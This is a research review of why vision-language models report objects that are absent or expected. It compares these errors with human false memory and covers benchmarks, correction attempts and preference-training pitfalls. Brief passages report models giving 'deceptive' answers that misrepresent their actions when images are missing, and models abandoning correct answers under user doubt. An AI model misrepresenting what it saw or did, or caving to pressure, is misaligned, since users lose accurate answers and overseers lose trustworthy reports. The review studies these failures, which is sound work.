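Imputation is a reasonable explanation, but it was proposed after the result was known. A test would compare the imagined diagnoses with how often each disease appears in clinics and in training images. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose. Many of the other imagined images were mundane. With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro identified a plant as a fiddle-leaf fig and read a note as a reminder to check the expiration date on the milk.

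### Training a model to notice

If models produce mirages because training never covers missing images, adding such cases should help. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company removed images and other essential content from some training requests, then rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't do the task. OpenAI tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. ("Deceptive" is OpenAI's term for answers that misrepresent a model's reasoning or actions.) But GPT-5 still produced many mirages in the tests by Asadi and colleagues. The questions and graders differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest the improvement may not extend to every kind of question.

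Ahmed and colleagues examined what such training has to include. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, then tested each version with the correct image, a black image, an unrelated image, and a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray. The table shows how often each version produced mirages for each wrong or black image, and how often it failed to answer questions about the correct image.

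| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Unrelated image | Correct image, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| all four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on ordinary examples made mirages much more common, which supports the claim that they come from training. Adding black images taught the model to recognise black images and little else. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images also helped little, leaving an overall mirage rate of 77%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to make the answer more probable with the right image than with wrong ones, but mirages stayed about as common. The lack of practice with missing images therefore seems to matter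 more than the weak penalty for ignoring images.

Across ten models, the researchers' full method reduced mirages from 45–88% of responses to 3–18%. But the last column of the table shows a drawback. If we treat answering as saying "yes, this is the right image", the figures for wrong images of the same kind imply that d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.7, while c rose from −0.9 to 0.1. The model became more reluctant to answer without getting better at telling the right X-ray from the wrong one. The estimate is rough, partly because the judge did not count a response as a mirage if it accurately described the wrong image.

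### Can a model ignore an image it does have?

A model could also answer from expectation even when it is given the correct image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the hidden states of two open models. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model answered that it couldn't tell when the image was missing. They also reworded each question four times, which for some questions changed how the model behaved without the image.

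With pairs of rewordings that had different labels, linear probes identified the mirage-like answers 57% to 75% of the time on individual benchmarks, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was mostly less accurate. Probes that used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image reached up to 97%, but this result is almost circular. The hidden states covered the response as well as the question, and a model that declines to answer without the image produces very different words from one that repeats its answer, which is the same difference the label depended on.

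The label also can't show that a model ignored the image. If a model expects chairs in a dining room and the image contains chairs, it will rightly give the same answer before and after seeing the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model picks the answer that the text makes likely, which would be closer to an educated guess. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that, which would be closer to a false memory. Their evidence is that mirage-like answers were easiest to identify on a set of radiology questions whose wording gave few clues to the answer. They present the idea as a hypothesis because testing it would require changing the model's hidden states.

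### Objects in the wrong scene

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used image-editing software to replace one object in ordinary photographs with another of the same type, or with something that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one office scene, they replaced a laptop with a large piece of ham. They then asked six models to name the object in a given region.

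They named about 80% of the original objects and same-type replacements correctly, 50% of the other replacements that fitted the scene well, and 40% of those that fitted moderately or badly. Poor fit can't explain the drop from 80% to 50%, because the replacements in the 50% group suited their scenes. Those objects may have been harder to draw convincingly or to name. The effect of fit is the smaller drop from 50% to 40%.

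The models named badly fitting objects better as more visual noise covered the surroundings, so the surroundings had been misleading them. When moderate noise covered the object, accuracy fell to about 50% for original objects and almost to zero for badly fitting ones. The models were apparently naming what the surroundings suggested, which works only if the object belongs there. Their correct answers could therefore have come from the surroundings rather than the object, just as students could have inferred the typewriter in Brewer and Treyens's office without remembering it.

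Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built ContraSense, a benchmark of generated pictures that break expectations in other ways, such as a black banana, a cat that towers over a city and a burning ice cube. Another benchmark, VLMBias, alters familiar objects, for example by giving an animal an extra leg. ContraSense has six multiple-choice questions for each picture. People scored 96%, while GPT-4.1, the best and newest of the eight models tested, scored 60%. On ordinary pictures, the models scored between 79% and 92%.

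A picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right, so the models score lower than they would on a per-question average. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's score of 60% would mean it answered about 92% of the individual questions correctly, compared with about 99% for people. GPT-4.1 also wrote the captions and questions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the pictures with visual noise and asked the models one type of question from each set. The models still answered more than 95% of the commonsense questions about ordinary pictures correctly, but did much worse on the questions about what was odd in the unusual ones. The high score mainly shows that the commonsense questions didn't need a picture, and a person could probably have answered most of them without one too. So part of the gap between ordinary and unusual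 pictures could come from easier questions in the ordinary set.

GPT-4.1 scored 62% on pictures of objects in unlikely places and 45% on pictures of things in an impossible state or with the wrong function. So an object's poor fit with its surroundings can't account for most of the difficulty. This agrees with the fairly small effect of fit in COOCo.

### What has improved

Older captioning models made far more of these errors than recent ones. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 MSCOCO photographs and 100 film stills of people interacting. The four early models often named things that weren't there, such as a frisbee. The five later ones, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never did. The later models' descriptions were about as close to the best human description as other highly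 ranked human descriptions were.

The later models had instructions to write a single sentence and leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene. Following this prompt rarely requires mentioning a chair, whether or not there is one. Brevity doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the early captioners also wrote short sentences and still hallucinated. But the result is weak evidence about longer descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL, also a recent model, often named objects that weren't there in Saini and colleagues' tests. Murlidaran and Eckstein also did not choose pictures because they lacked something expected.

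The researchers covered a third of each picture at a time and measured how much this changed the descriptions. The one type of error that remained was that the regions that mattered most to a model were sometimes not those that mattered most to people. Models may reach the same description in a different way, for example by relying more on the background. However, each correlation was based on only three regions per picture, so it could easily be low by chance.

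### How far does the comparison with people go?

Some computational models of human memory also generate plausible details. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) describes a model in which one network stores individual experiences and replays them to train a second network, which learns to rebuild experiences from a compressed code. The model recalls an experience by combining stored unusual details with the second network's predictions for the rest. The simulations reproduce schema-based distortions, including boundary extension, in which people remember a picture as showing more of a scene than it did. In people, such distortions increase as the brain consolidates a memory.

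*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies a similar idea to text. The researchers stored 500 short stories in compressed form, had a generative network reconstruct them, and then trained the network on its own reconstructions. The reconstructions moved closer to the stored stories, but some distortions remained. Both models are in effect working versions of Bartlett's second theory, with an account his version lacked of how specific memories and general knowledge combine.

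A multimodal model still has the image vectors while it writes, whereas the memory models have already lost many details when recall begins. Captioning is therefore closer to describing a picture in plain view than to recalling one. People seldom add objects when they can see the picture, as Bainbridge, Hall and Baker's drawing study showed. Comparing a model's captions with human recall thus makes the model's errors look more human than they are.

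If both kinds of error happen because expectations fill in for lost detail, degrading an image should increase a model's false reports of expected objects much more than of unexpected ones. The noise experiments by Merlo and colleagues offer some support for this prediction, but they tested the naming of objects that were present, not reports of absent ones. Training can also change how a model responds to lost detail. Ahmed and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL to decline, and it did so increasingly often as they blurred the correct image, from 22% of the time to 75%.

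People learn what to expect in a room by being in rooms, while models learn it from pictures and written descriptions. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, compared 18 models with more than 2,000 people on 15 tasks. The models came close to people when naming and describing scenes, but did worse at identifying what someone could do there, such as where they could sit. The researchers found that captions rarely contain this information, perhaps because people don't write down what is obvious.

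If captions tend to mention noteworthy things rather than obvious ones, models and people should make different mistakes. Models should be more likely to wrongly report seeing things that captions often mention, and people to wrongly report things that are common in real rooms but rarely mentioned, such as light switches. Yes/no questions would test this best, because in free descriptions people also leave out things they consider obvious.

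The evidence on odd objects is harder to interpret. People tend to notice and remember them. Merlo and colleagues found that a small LLaVA model also gave more attention to objects that fitted the scene badly, even when it named them wrongly. In this dataset, attention was lowest about three-quarters of the way up the scale of fit and rose slightly for the objects that fitted best. The researchers point out that people's eye movements follow a similar U-shaped pattern, but most of the model's curve falls, and attention weights are a different measure from eye movements. A similar pattern of attention also doesn't imply similar errors.

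People can also say they are unsure, as Yacoby and colleagues' participants did more often after a day's delay. People can even doubt a memory that still feels vivid. *Unringing the bell* recounts how the psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child, and kept the mental image after learning she had made the story up.

But people often don't doubt their false memories, and the wording of a question can change what they report. In the classic experiment described in *Visual memory*, people watched films of car crashes and then estimated the speed of the cars. Their estimates averaged 32 miles per hour when the question used the verb "contacted" for the collision and 41 when it used "smashed". Asking a model about an image that wasn't provided is a more extreme case, because the question presupposes the whole scene.

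The nearest test in people is probably Schnider and colleagues' set of questions about things that don't exist. Confabulating patients were no more likely than other patients to answer them. For a direct comparison, researchers could ask healthy people about a photograph that wasn't in a set they had just studied, wording the questions as if they had seen it. If most said they didn't remember it, mirages would have little in common with ordinary human memory errors, even where the imagined details were just as typical.

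## Why do warnings and second looks leave plausible errors in place?

People can falsely remember seeing books in an office because offices usually have books, so warning them about this tendency should help. Psychologists have tested such warnings mainly with word lists that lead people to remember a word that wasn't on the list, and the results depend on when the warning comes.

In 1997, David Gallo and two colleagues explained the effect to some students before they studied any lists and urged them to avoid the mistake. They falsely recognised the missing words less often than unwarned students, but the error did not disappear. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott later compared timings and found that a warning after the lists, just before the test, had little effect. A student who knows the trick in advance can work out that "bed", "rest" and "tired" all point to "sleep", and notice that nobody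 has said it. A student warned after the lists knows that some familiar-seeming words were not on them, but it is too late to check which ones.

### Why expected objects are hard to doubt

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for judging where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that people infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, rather than reading it from a stored label. Memories of things people saw tend to have more colour, detail and sense of place than memories of things they imagined, which tend to include more traces of the effort of imagining.

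These cues help little when the object is expected. Imagining books in an office takes almost no effort, and anyone who has seen hundreds of bookshelves can picture one in detail. The books also fit everything else the student remembers about the room, so they pass any check for plausibility.

Striking objects offer a further cue, because people can reason that they would have remembered them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people later remember 90% of the skulls they see on desks but only 40% of the books, and never remember either one falsely. Not remembering a skull is then ten-to-one evidence that there wasn't one, since people remember no skull in 10% of offices that have one and in all offices that don't. Not remembering books is only about 1.7-to-one evidence that there were none. If 80% of offices have books, a student who remembers none should still think it 71% likely that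 there were some. If the office had no books, careful reflection can therefore leave the student's error in place, or even strengthen it.

### Adopting someone else's error

Expected objects can also enter memory through other people's reports. In *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021) showed 20 older adults photographs of six household scenes, such as a kitchen and a toolbox. After four minutes of arithmetic, each participant took turns recalling objects with an absent partner, whose supposed answers were on cards. For three of the scenes, the cards included two objects missing from the photograph. For the pantry, these were milk, which people commonly name as something found there, and a dustpan, which they rarely name. Participants then recalled every scene alone. The researchers compared them with 20 younger adults from an earlier study that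 used the same procedure.

Both groups recalled the absent objects more often after reading them on the cards, and many participants said at the time that they remembered seeing these objects. The older adults recalled fewer real objects (31% versus 45%), but they were not significantly more likely to adopt false ones. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

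Carnero-Sierra and Menor also conclude that typical objects are more contagious than untypical ones. People did falsely recall typical objects more often, but the analysis found no significant interaction between an object's typicality and whether it appeared on the cards, so people may report typical objects more often with or without a suggestion. The typical object also always came earlier on the cards. The measure of typicality was a little odd too, since it counted a pillow as untypical of a bedroom. Only one of 21 people in a pilot study had named a pillow, presumably because pillows are too obvious to mention.

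In 2002, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger used a similar procedure and warned some participants that the other person might have made mistakes. The warning reduced the number of false objects people adopted but did not eliminate them. It may have helped by giving people something specific to check, such as who had mentioned the milk. A student who imagined books on a shelf has no other person to connect them with.

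### Confident errors that people do correct

Confident errors do not always resist correction. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the right answers and tested them again. People were *more* likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, an effect known as hypercorrection. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will be surprised to learn that it is Canberra, and so may pay more attention to the correction. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so the right answer may already be partly familiar. But later research found that when people had forgotten the correction a week later, they often went back to their confident error.

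The crucial difference from the memory studies is that the feedback gave the right answer to each question. A general warning leaves people to work out which of their memories are false, and nobody showed the students the office again. If they had seen it again, they would probably have easily corrected their false memories of books, however sure they had been.

### Familiar things with one part changed

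Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of correction on multimodal models in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images in seven groups. Five groups show something familiar with one element changed, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes, a flag missing a star, a chessboard missing a knight or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The other two groups contain optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. The questions use neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

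Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On VLMBias, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version of the subject. These averages slightly understate the models' errors, because the illusions use yes/no questions and include unaltered versions. Without the illusions, accuracy was about 11%, and about 80% of answers matched the usual version or the surrounding pattern. For animals, the figures were 2% and 94%.

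People have little trouble with the pictures when they have time to look. The researchers showed altered and unaltered animals to 78 people for different lengths of time. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, these figures were 94% and 5%. Half of the pictures were altered, so participants could learn to expect oddities, which may have helped them. The results still suggest that people rely on the usual answer after a glimpse, but not when they can look properly.

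### What each correction achieved

The table shows the main attempts by Vo and colleagues to correct the models. "Usual answers" are those that match the unaltered version.

| Correction | Model | Correct answers | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge | average of five | 17.1% → 18.9% | not reported |
| Request to double-check | average of five | 17.1% → 19.8% | not reported |
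| Background removed | average of five | 17.1% → 38.1% | 75.7% → 35.1% |
| Two worked examples, animals only | o4-mini | 0.2% → 1.8% | 97.3% → 80.5% |
| Two worked examples, animals only | GPT-4.1 | 9.5% → 25.3% | 79.7% → 70.7% |
| Examples marked as verified, plus a hint | o4-mini | 0.2% → 8.3% | 97.3% → 13.0% |
| Examples marked as verified, plus a hint | GPT-4.1 | 9.5% → 60.8% | 79.7% → 30.4% |
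| Image tools, largest images only | o4-mini | 23.2% → 25.1% | 71.0% → 68.9% |

The two general requests barely helped. Removing the background helped far more than any other correction the researchers tried on all five models. They cut photographed objects out of their surroundings and redrew many of the flags, boards and grids to look less like the originals. Usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 21, because other wrong answers increased from about 7% to 27%. Without the familiar setting, the models stopped giving the usual answer about half the time, but they often could not count well enough to give the right one.

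The hint had an even more lopsided effect on o4-mini. After worked examples showing a four-legged and a five-legged animal with correct labels, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs, the model largely stopped giving the usual number. But 79% of its answers were other wrong numbers, up from under 3%, and its responses sometimes questioned the labels on the examples. Like a warning given to a person just before a memory test, the hint was a reason to doubt the obvious answer but didn't supply a better one.

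GPT-4.1's improvement to 61% may not reflect better counting, though it looks much more impressive. Three-quarters of the altered animals were mammals, all with five legs, like the altered animal in the example. A model that ignored the picture and always answered "five" would have scored 75%. The hint therefore supplied most of the answer, as feedback does in hypercorrection experiments.

For models that reason before answering, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, peaked at about 40%, and then declined. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, but they compared answers that happened to involve more or less reasoning. Models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, so difficulty could cause both the long reasoning and the errors. On 36% of the questions, o3 did no reasoning.

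### Do current models do better?

GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, scored 31% on VLMBias. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animal legs only 5%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of realistic pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models chose from four possible counts and mostly had reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count.

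People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are for the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so individuals probably did a little worse. The average for models was much higher than on VLMBias, but the tests use different pictures, so the difference does not measure how much models have improved. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below some of the open models.

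Overlooking an extra leg is only loosely comparable to reporting a chair that isn't there, because a model that answers "four" has missed something in the picture rather than added something to it. In CounterCount, models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when a picture lacked a part, such as a leg, but only 22% to 36% of the time when it had extra parts. A missing part seems harder to notice than an added one, so VLMBias, where most animals and logos gained a part, may understate how firmly models report expected things that are absent.

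Alzahrani and colleagues also gave the models a warning similar to those given to people, telling them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, on altered pictures and hardly changed on normal ones. So the small improvement was real, and the models had not simply become reluctant to give the usual answers. The same warning made almost no difference to people, who had hardly any errors to correct.

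Reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in the four open models tested with it. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models. The gain from blurring is much smaller than the gain from removing backgrounds in VLMBias, perhaps because a sharp leg or feather still shows what kind of animal is in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so it is mostly the picture rather than the subject's name that leads models to give the usual count.

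Tests of a wider range of visual tasks also suggest that perception is the main problem. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning correctly from that misreading will not help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. Because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about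 things the picture does not directly show, and only 5% to logical reasoning.

### Why asking again brings back the same answer

A model asked to double-check usually works from the same image vectors and learned expectations as before, whereas a person who looks at a photograph again can direct their eyes to the floor beside the table and see details they missed. The model might extract something it missed the first time, which could explain the small gains in VLMBias. But if it extracts nothing new, the likelihood ratio for the second look is 1, and the expected object remains as probable as it was.

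Repeated attempts show how strongly the errors recur. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on VLMBias five times, and their average accuracy was 17.9%. If every attempt at every question had an independent 17.9% chance of success, the share of questions with at least one right answer in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.179)⁵ ≈ 63%

The actual share was 27%. A model's most common answer to a question made up 93% of its attempts on average, so the models got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A majority vote among several answers would therefore mostly confirm the usual count. The models' reported confidence averaged 91%, so it gave no obvious warning either.

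The mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* are occasional, so comparing several answers could reveal many of them. The five best models got 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every one of four closely related questions correctly. Comparing answers would not help when a model calls a five-legged puma four-legged every time.

Asking a different model may not help either. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception, eight models all failed the same 16% of questions in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. This shows that agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, but not that they share the same expectations, since some of the questions may be beyond current vision systems.

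### How one false object leads to another

The first answer can also make the second one worse, because a model's own words, including false ones, influence what it writes next. Suppose a model is describing the chairless dining room. If it has written "a wooden table with a vase", the probability that it will go on to mention people might be 5%. If it has written "a wooden table with chairs around it", the probability might be 15% for the same picture, because chairs often have people sitting on them. When someone then asks the model to check the description, the chairs and any people it mentioned are part of the text it works from.

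*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early errors cause later ones. As in earlier studies, false objects became more common later in captions, but that could be because the model had run out of visible things to mention. So the researchers kept the image the same and changed the text. When they removed false objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones. Removing them from the third sentence had similar effects.

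This is good evidence that what a model has already written affects its later errors. It shows less clearly that the false object itself is responsible, since a sentence that names only real objects also gives the model better material to continue from. To test the false object's effect separately, researchers could add one to an otherwise identical sentence, sometimes an expected object such as a chair and sometimes an unexpected one such as a giraffe. If associations drive the spread, the chair should lead the model to mention more dining-room objects than the giraffe does.

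### Do challenges make models abandon right answers?

Asking a model to reconsider can also introduce errors. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that several text assistants often gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt and asked whether they were sure. Those models are now old, and expressing doubt puts more pressure on a model than neutrally asking it to double-check.

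For VLMBias, Vo and colleagues report only the net effect of double-checking. A gain of 2.7 points could mean that 3% of answers changed from wrong to right and 0.3% from right to wrong, or 10% and 7.3%. Most of the models' first answers were also wrong, so few correct answers could be changed to wrong ones. Challenging their answers about the unaltered pictures would better test whether double-checking makes models abandon correct answers, since those answers were all correct. The warning in CounterCount hardly changed accuracy on normal pictures, which is reassuring, but it came with the question and did not challenge an answer the model had already given.

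### Corrections that bring new evidence

A crop or an enlargement can give a model details that its first view lacked. In VLMBias, o4-mini used its image tools on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those averaged 52%, compared with 25% overall. But the model chose when to use the tools, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even with the tools, it counted correctly on only 8% of the animal questions.

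Newer models that inspect more do not always score much higher either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of scientific image reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. This comparison can't show how either model would have scored if it had inspected more or less.

How a model inspects the image seems to matter more. Some small models learn during training to point to each item before counting. One of these, Molmo-72B, counted animal legs correctly 90% of the time when it pointed, compared with 49% across all its attempts. Instructing ordinary models to locate each leg before counting did not significantly improve their accuracy. They could appear to follow the instruction without finding the extra leg.

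A separate object detector is the most direct source of new evidence about missing objects. Suppose a detector reports chairs in 90% of the rooms that have them and 10% of the rooms that don't. If it finds no chair, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With prior odds of 4 to 1, the probability of a chair falls from 80% to about 31%. If a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors also finds none, the probability falls to about 5%. However, detectors trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes, in which case the second provides less new evidence. Detectors can also report expected objects that are not there, as happened with the baseball cap in HalluScope.

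Peng and colleagues used two detectors and treated an object as absent only when both failed to find it. Checking each sentence this way while the model wrote its caption reduced mentions of absent objects without making the captions less varied. But generating several versions of each sentence made captioning slow, so the researchers used the detectors' results to train the model instead.

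## Why can preference training miss plausible errors?

Peng and colleagues used their detectors to make examples for preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. This should help with errors like the missing chair, because each example can pair a false report with an accurate one. But what the model learns depends on how the two responses were chosen and what the training objective rewards.

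### How a preference pair is made

Each example has an image, a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. People can rank a model's answers, or they can correct the false parts of an answer, so that the corrected text becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Because this is slow, developers often use another model as the judge. For the VLFeedback dataset, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 multimodal models. Developers can also use an object detector and reject any sentence that mentions something it does not detect.

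The easiest way to build a preference pair is to take a reasonable response and insert an error. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) mainly used BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs. BPO's rejected responses came either from a model shown a weakened image or from a language model told to add mistakes.

Most of this research uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The loss for one pair is

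loss = −log σ(m)

m = β [log (π(y⁺ | v, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | v, x)) − log (π(y⁻ | v, x) / π_ref(y⁻ | v, x))]

Here v is the image, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training. The constant β, often 0.1, scales the effect of changes in these probabilities. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) maps the margin m to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

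### One pair, two ways to learn from it

Suppose that, for the image of the chairless dining room, the preferred response is "A wooden table with a vase." and the rejected one is "A wooden table with a vase and two chairs." The words they share contribute equally to both halves of the formula and cancel. This leaves only what follows "vase", which is a full stop in the preferred response and "and two chairs" in the rejected one.

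Say the model starts by giving the full stop a probability of 0.5 and the phrase 0.3. Nothing has changed from the frozen copy yet, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training then moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.05. With β at 0.1,

m = 0.1 × [log(0.7/0.5) − log(0.05/0.3)] ≈ 0.21

and the loss falls to 0.59. The table shows two ways this could happen, with invented probabilities for "and two chairs" when the photograph has no chairs and when it has two.

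| Model | No chairs in photograph | Two chairs in photograph | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "chairs" now tied to the image | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| "chairs" now less likely for every image | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Because the preference pair includes only the photograph without chairs, the loss is the same whether a model has become better at telling that photograph from one with chairs or has only become less likely to mention chairs. The second model will leave out real chairs. A model could also lower this loss by ending its sentences sooner.

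Other pairs can penalize the shortcut if their images contain real chairs and the preferred response mentions them. Datasets made by inserting false objects contain few such pairs, because the inserted object always appears in the rejected response.

### Does training make use of the image?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether preference training uses images by deleting them from 10,000 preference pairs. They trained a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, with and without the images. It scored about the same both ways on MMHalBench, a set of questions about pictures that GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6, and they concluded that DPO can teach preferences that ignore the image. But training with the images had only raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered its share of hallucinated answers from 58% to 56%, so there was little improvement to lose by removing them. The experiment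 shows that this particular training made poor use of the images.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, make a related point about the objective itself: the loss can fall to zero even if the added context contributes nothing to the preference. To measure the contribution, they gave models an accurate written description alongside the image and computed

contextual preference gain = m with the description − m without it

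After DPO and two of its variants, the gain from adding a description of the image was close to zero for most examples, which the researchers call context blindness. The term overstates the result, because the model had the image with or without the description, and a model that can see the floor is empty doesn't need a description of it.

### Do judges notice the extra chairs?

Preference training can only correct an error if a judge has rejected a response that contains it. A judge may miss a plausible error because it matches what the judge expects to see and the judge doesn't check it against the picture.

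Some evidence suggests that AI judges underuse images. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, cite earlier work in which giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5%, and in which judges favoured the more informative of two answers even when the image contradicted it. In their own audit, they gave nine judges an accurate piece of reasoning about an image and a copy with one visual detail falsified. A judge that ignored the image would score the accurate version higher at most about 50% of the time. Averaged over four datasets, the judges' rates ranged from 48% (Llama-3.2-Vision) to 87% (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

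The researchers then edited the images to make the false detail true. On the two main datasets, when the edit changed a detail the typical judge could otherwise read, that judge changed its verdict only about half the time. So most of these judges do use the image, but they miss many of the changes. Eight of the nine judges were a generation behind the current models, and the newest did best.

The audit covered charts and questions about images, but it did not compare expected objects with unexpected ones. The claim that judges miss plausible objects in particular is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since the same kinds of model gave far more false alarms about expected objects than about unexpected ones in HalluScope.

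For human raters, I know of no direct test.

It is conjecture that raters overlook expected objects, and whether they do probably depends on how long they look. Vo and colleagues' participants relied on the usual answer mainly after a brief glimpse, and a rater who checks two long descriptions in a hurry may do the same.

Even occasional misses would weaken the training. Suppose judges notice the false chairs 60% of the time and otherwise prefer the fuller response. Over many such labels, the average loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.6, which gives a margin m of about 0.4. If they notice a false giraffe 95% of the time, the best margin is about 2.9, so training would penalise the giraffe much more strongly. If judges noticed the chairs less than half the time, training would favour the response that includes them.

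*MJ1* (2026) proposes a judge that describes the image first, splits each response into claims, and checks the claims against its description. This should help with details the judge would otherwise skip. But if the description wrongly includes the chairs, the false claim about them will pass.

### Errors in the preferred response

The preferred response can contain the error too. If both responses mention chairs that aren't in the image and only the rejected one adds a lamp, the pair teaches the model not to mention the lamp and may even make it more likely to mention the chairs.

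In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this risk. They use the model's own captions as preferred responses, while acknowledging that these may already contain hallucinations, and add more errors to the same captions to make the rejected responses. When they used reference captions from LLaVA's training data instead, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a false object was unchanged at 38.1%, so errors in the model's own captions don't seem to have held the training back much. But the reference captions may have had similar errors, because a language model wrote them from human captions and object positions, without seeing the pictures.

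Detectors can also let errors into the preferred response, for example by reporting a chair that isn't there. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied how confident the detector had to be before an object was accepted. The share of responses with a false object was 4.0% at a threshold of 0.35, but 7.2% at 0.25 and 9.3% at 0.45. The researchers attribute the higher rate at 0.25 to wrong labels and the higher rate at 0.45 to a loss of useful examples.

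### Easy pairs, and mistakes the model would not make

A model learns more easily from an implausible error, such as a giraffe in a dining room, than from a plausible one, such as extra chairs. Qiu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each pair by how much better the preferred response matched the image than the rejected one, according to CLIP, and how much more probable it was, according to LLaVA-1.5. Pairs with small gaps are harder. In the dining room example, the full stop has a probability of 0.5 and "and two chairs" 0.3, a gap of about 0.5 in log probability. If "and a giraffe" had a probability of 0.0001, the gap would be 8.5.

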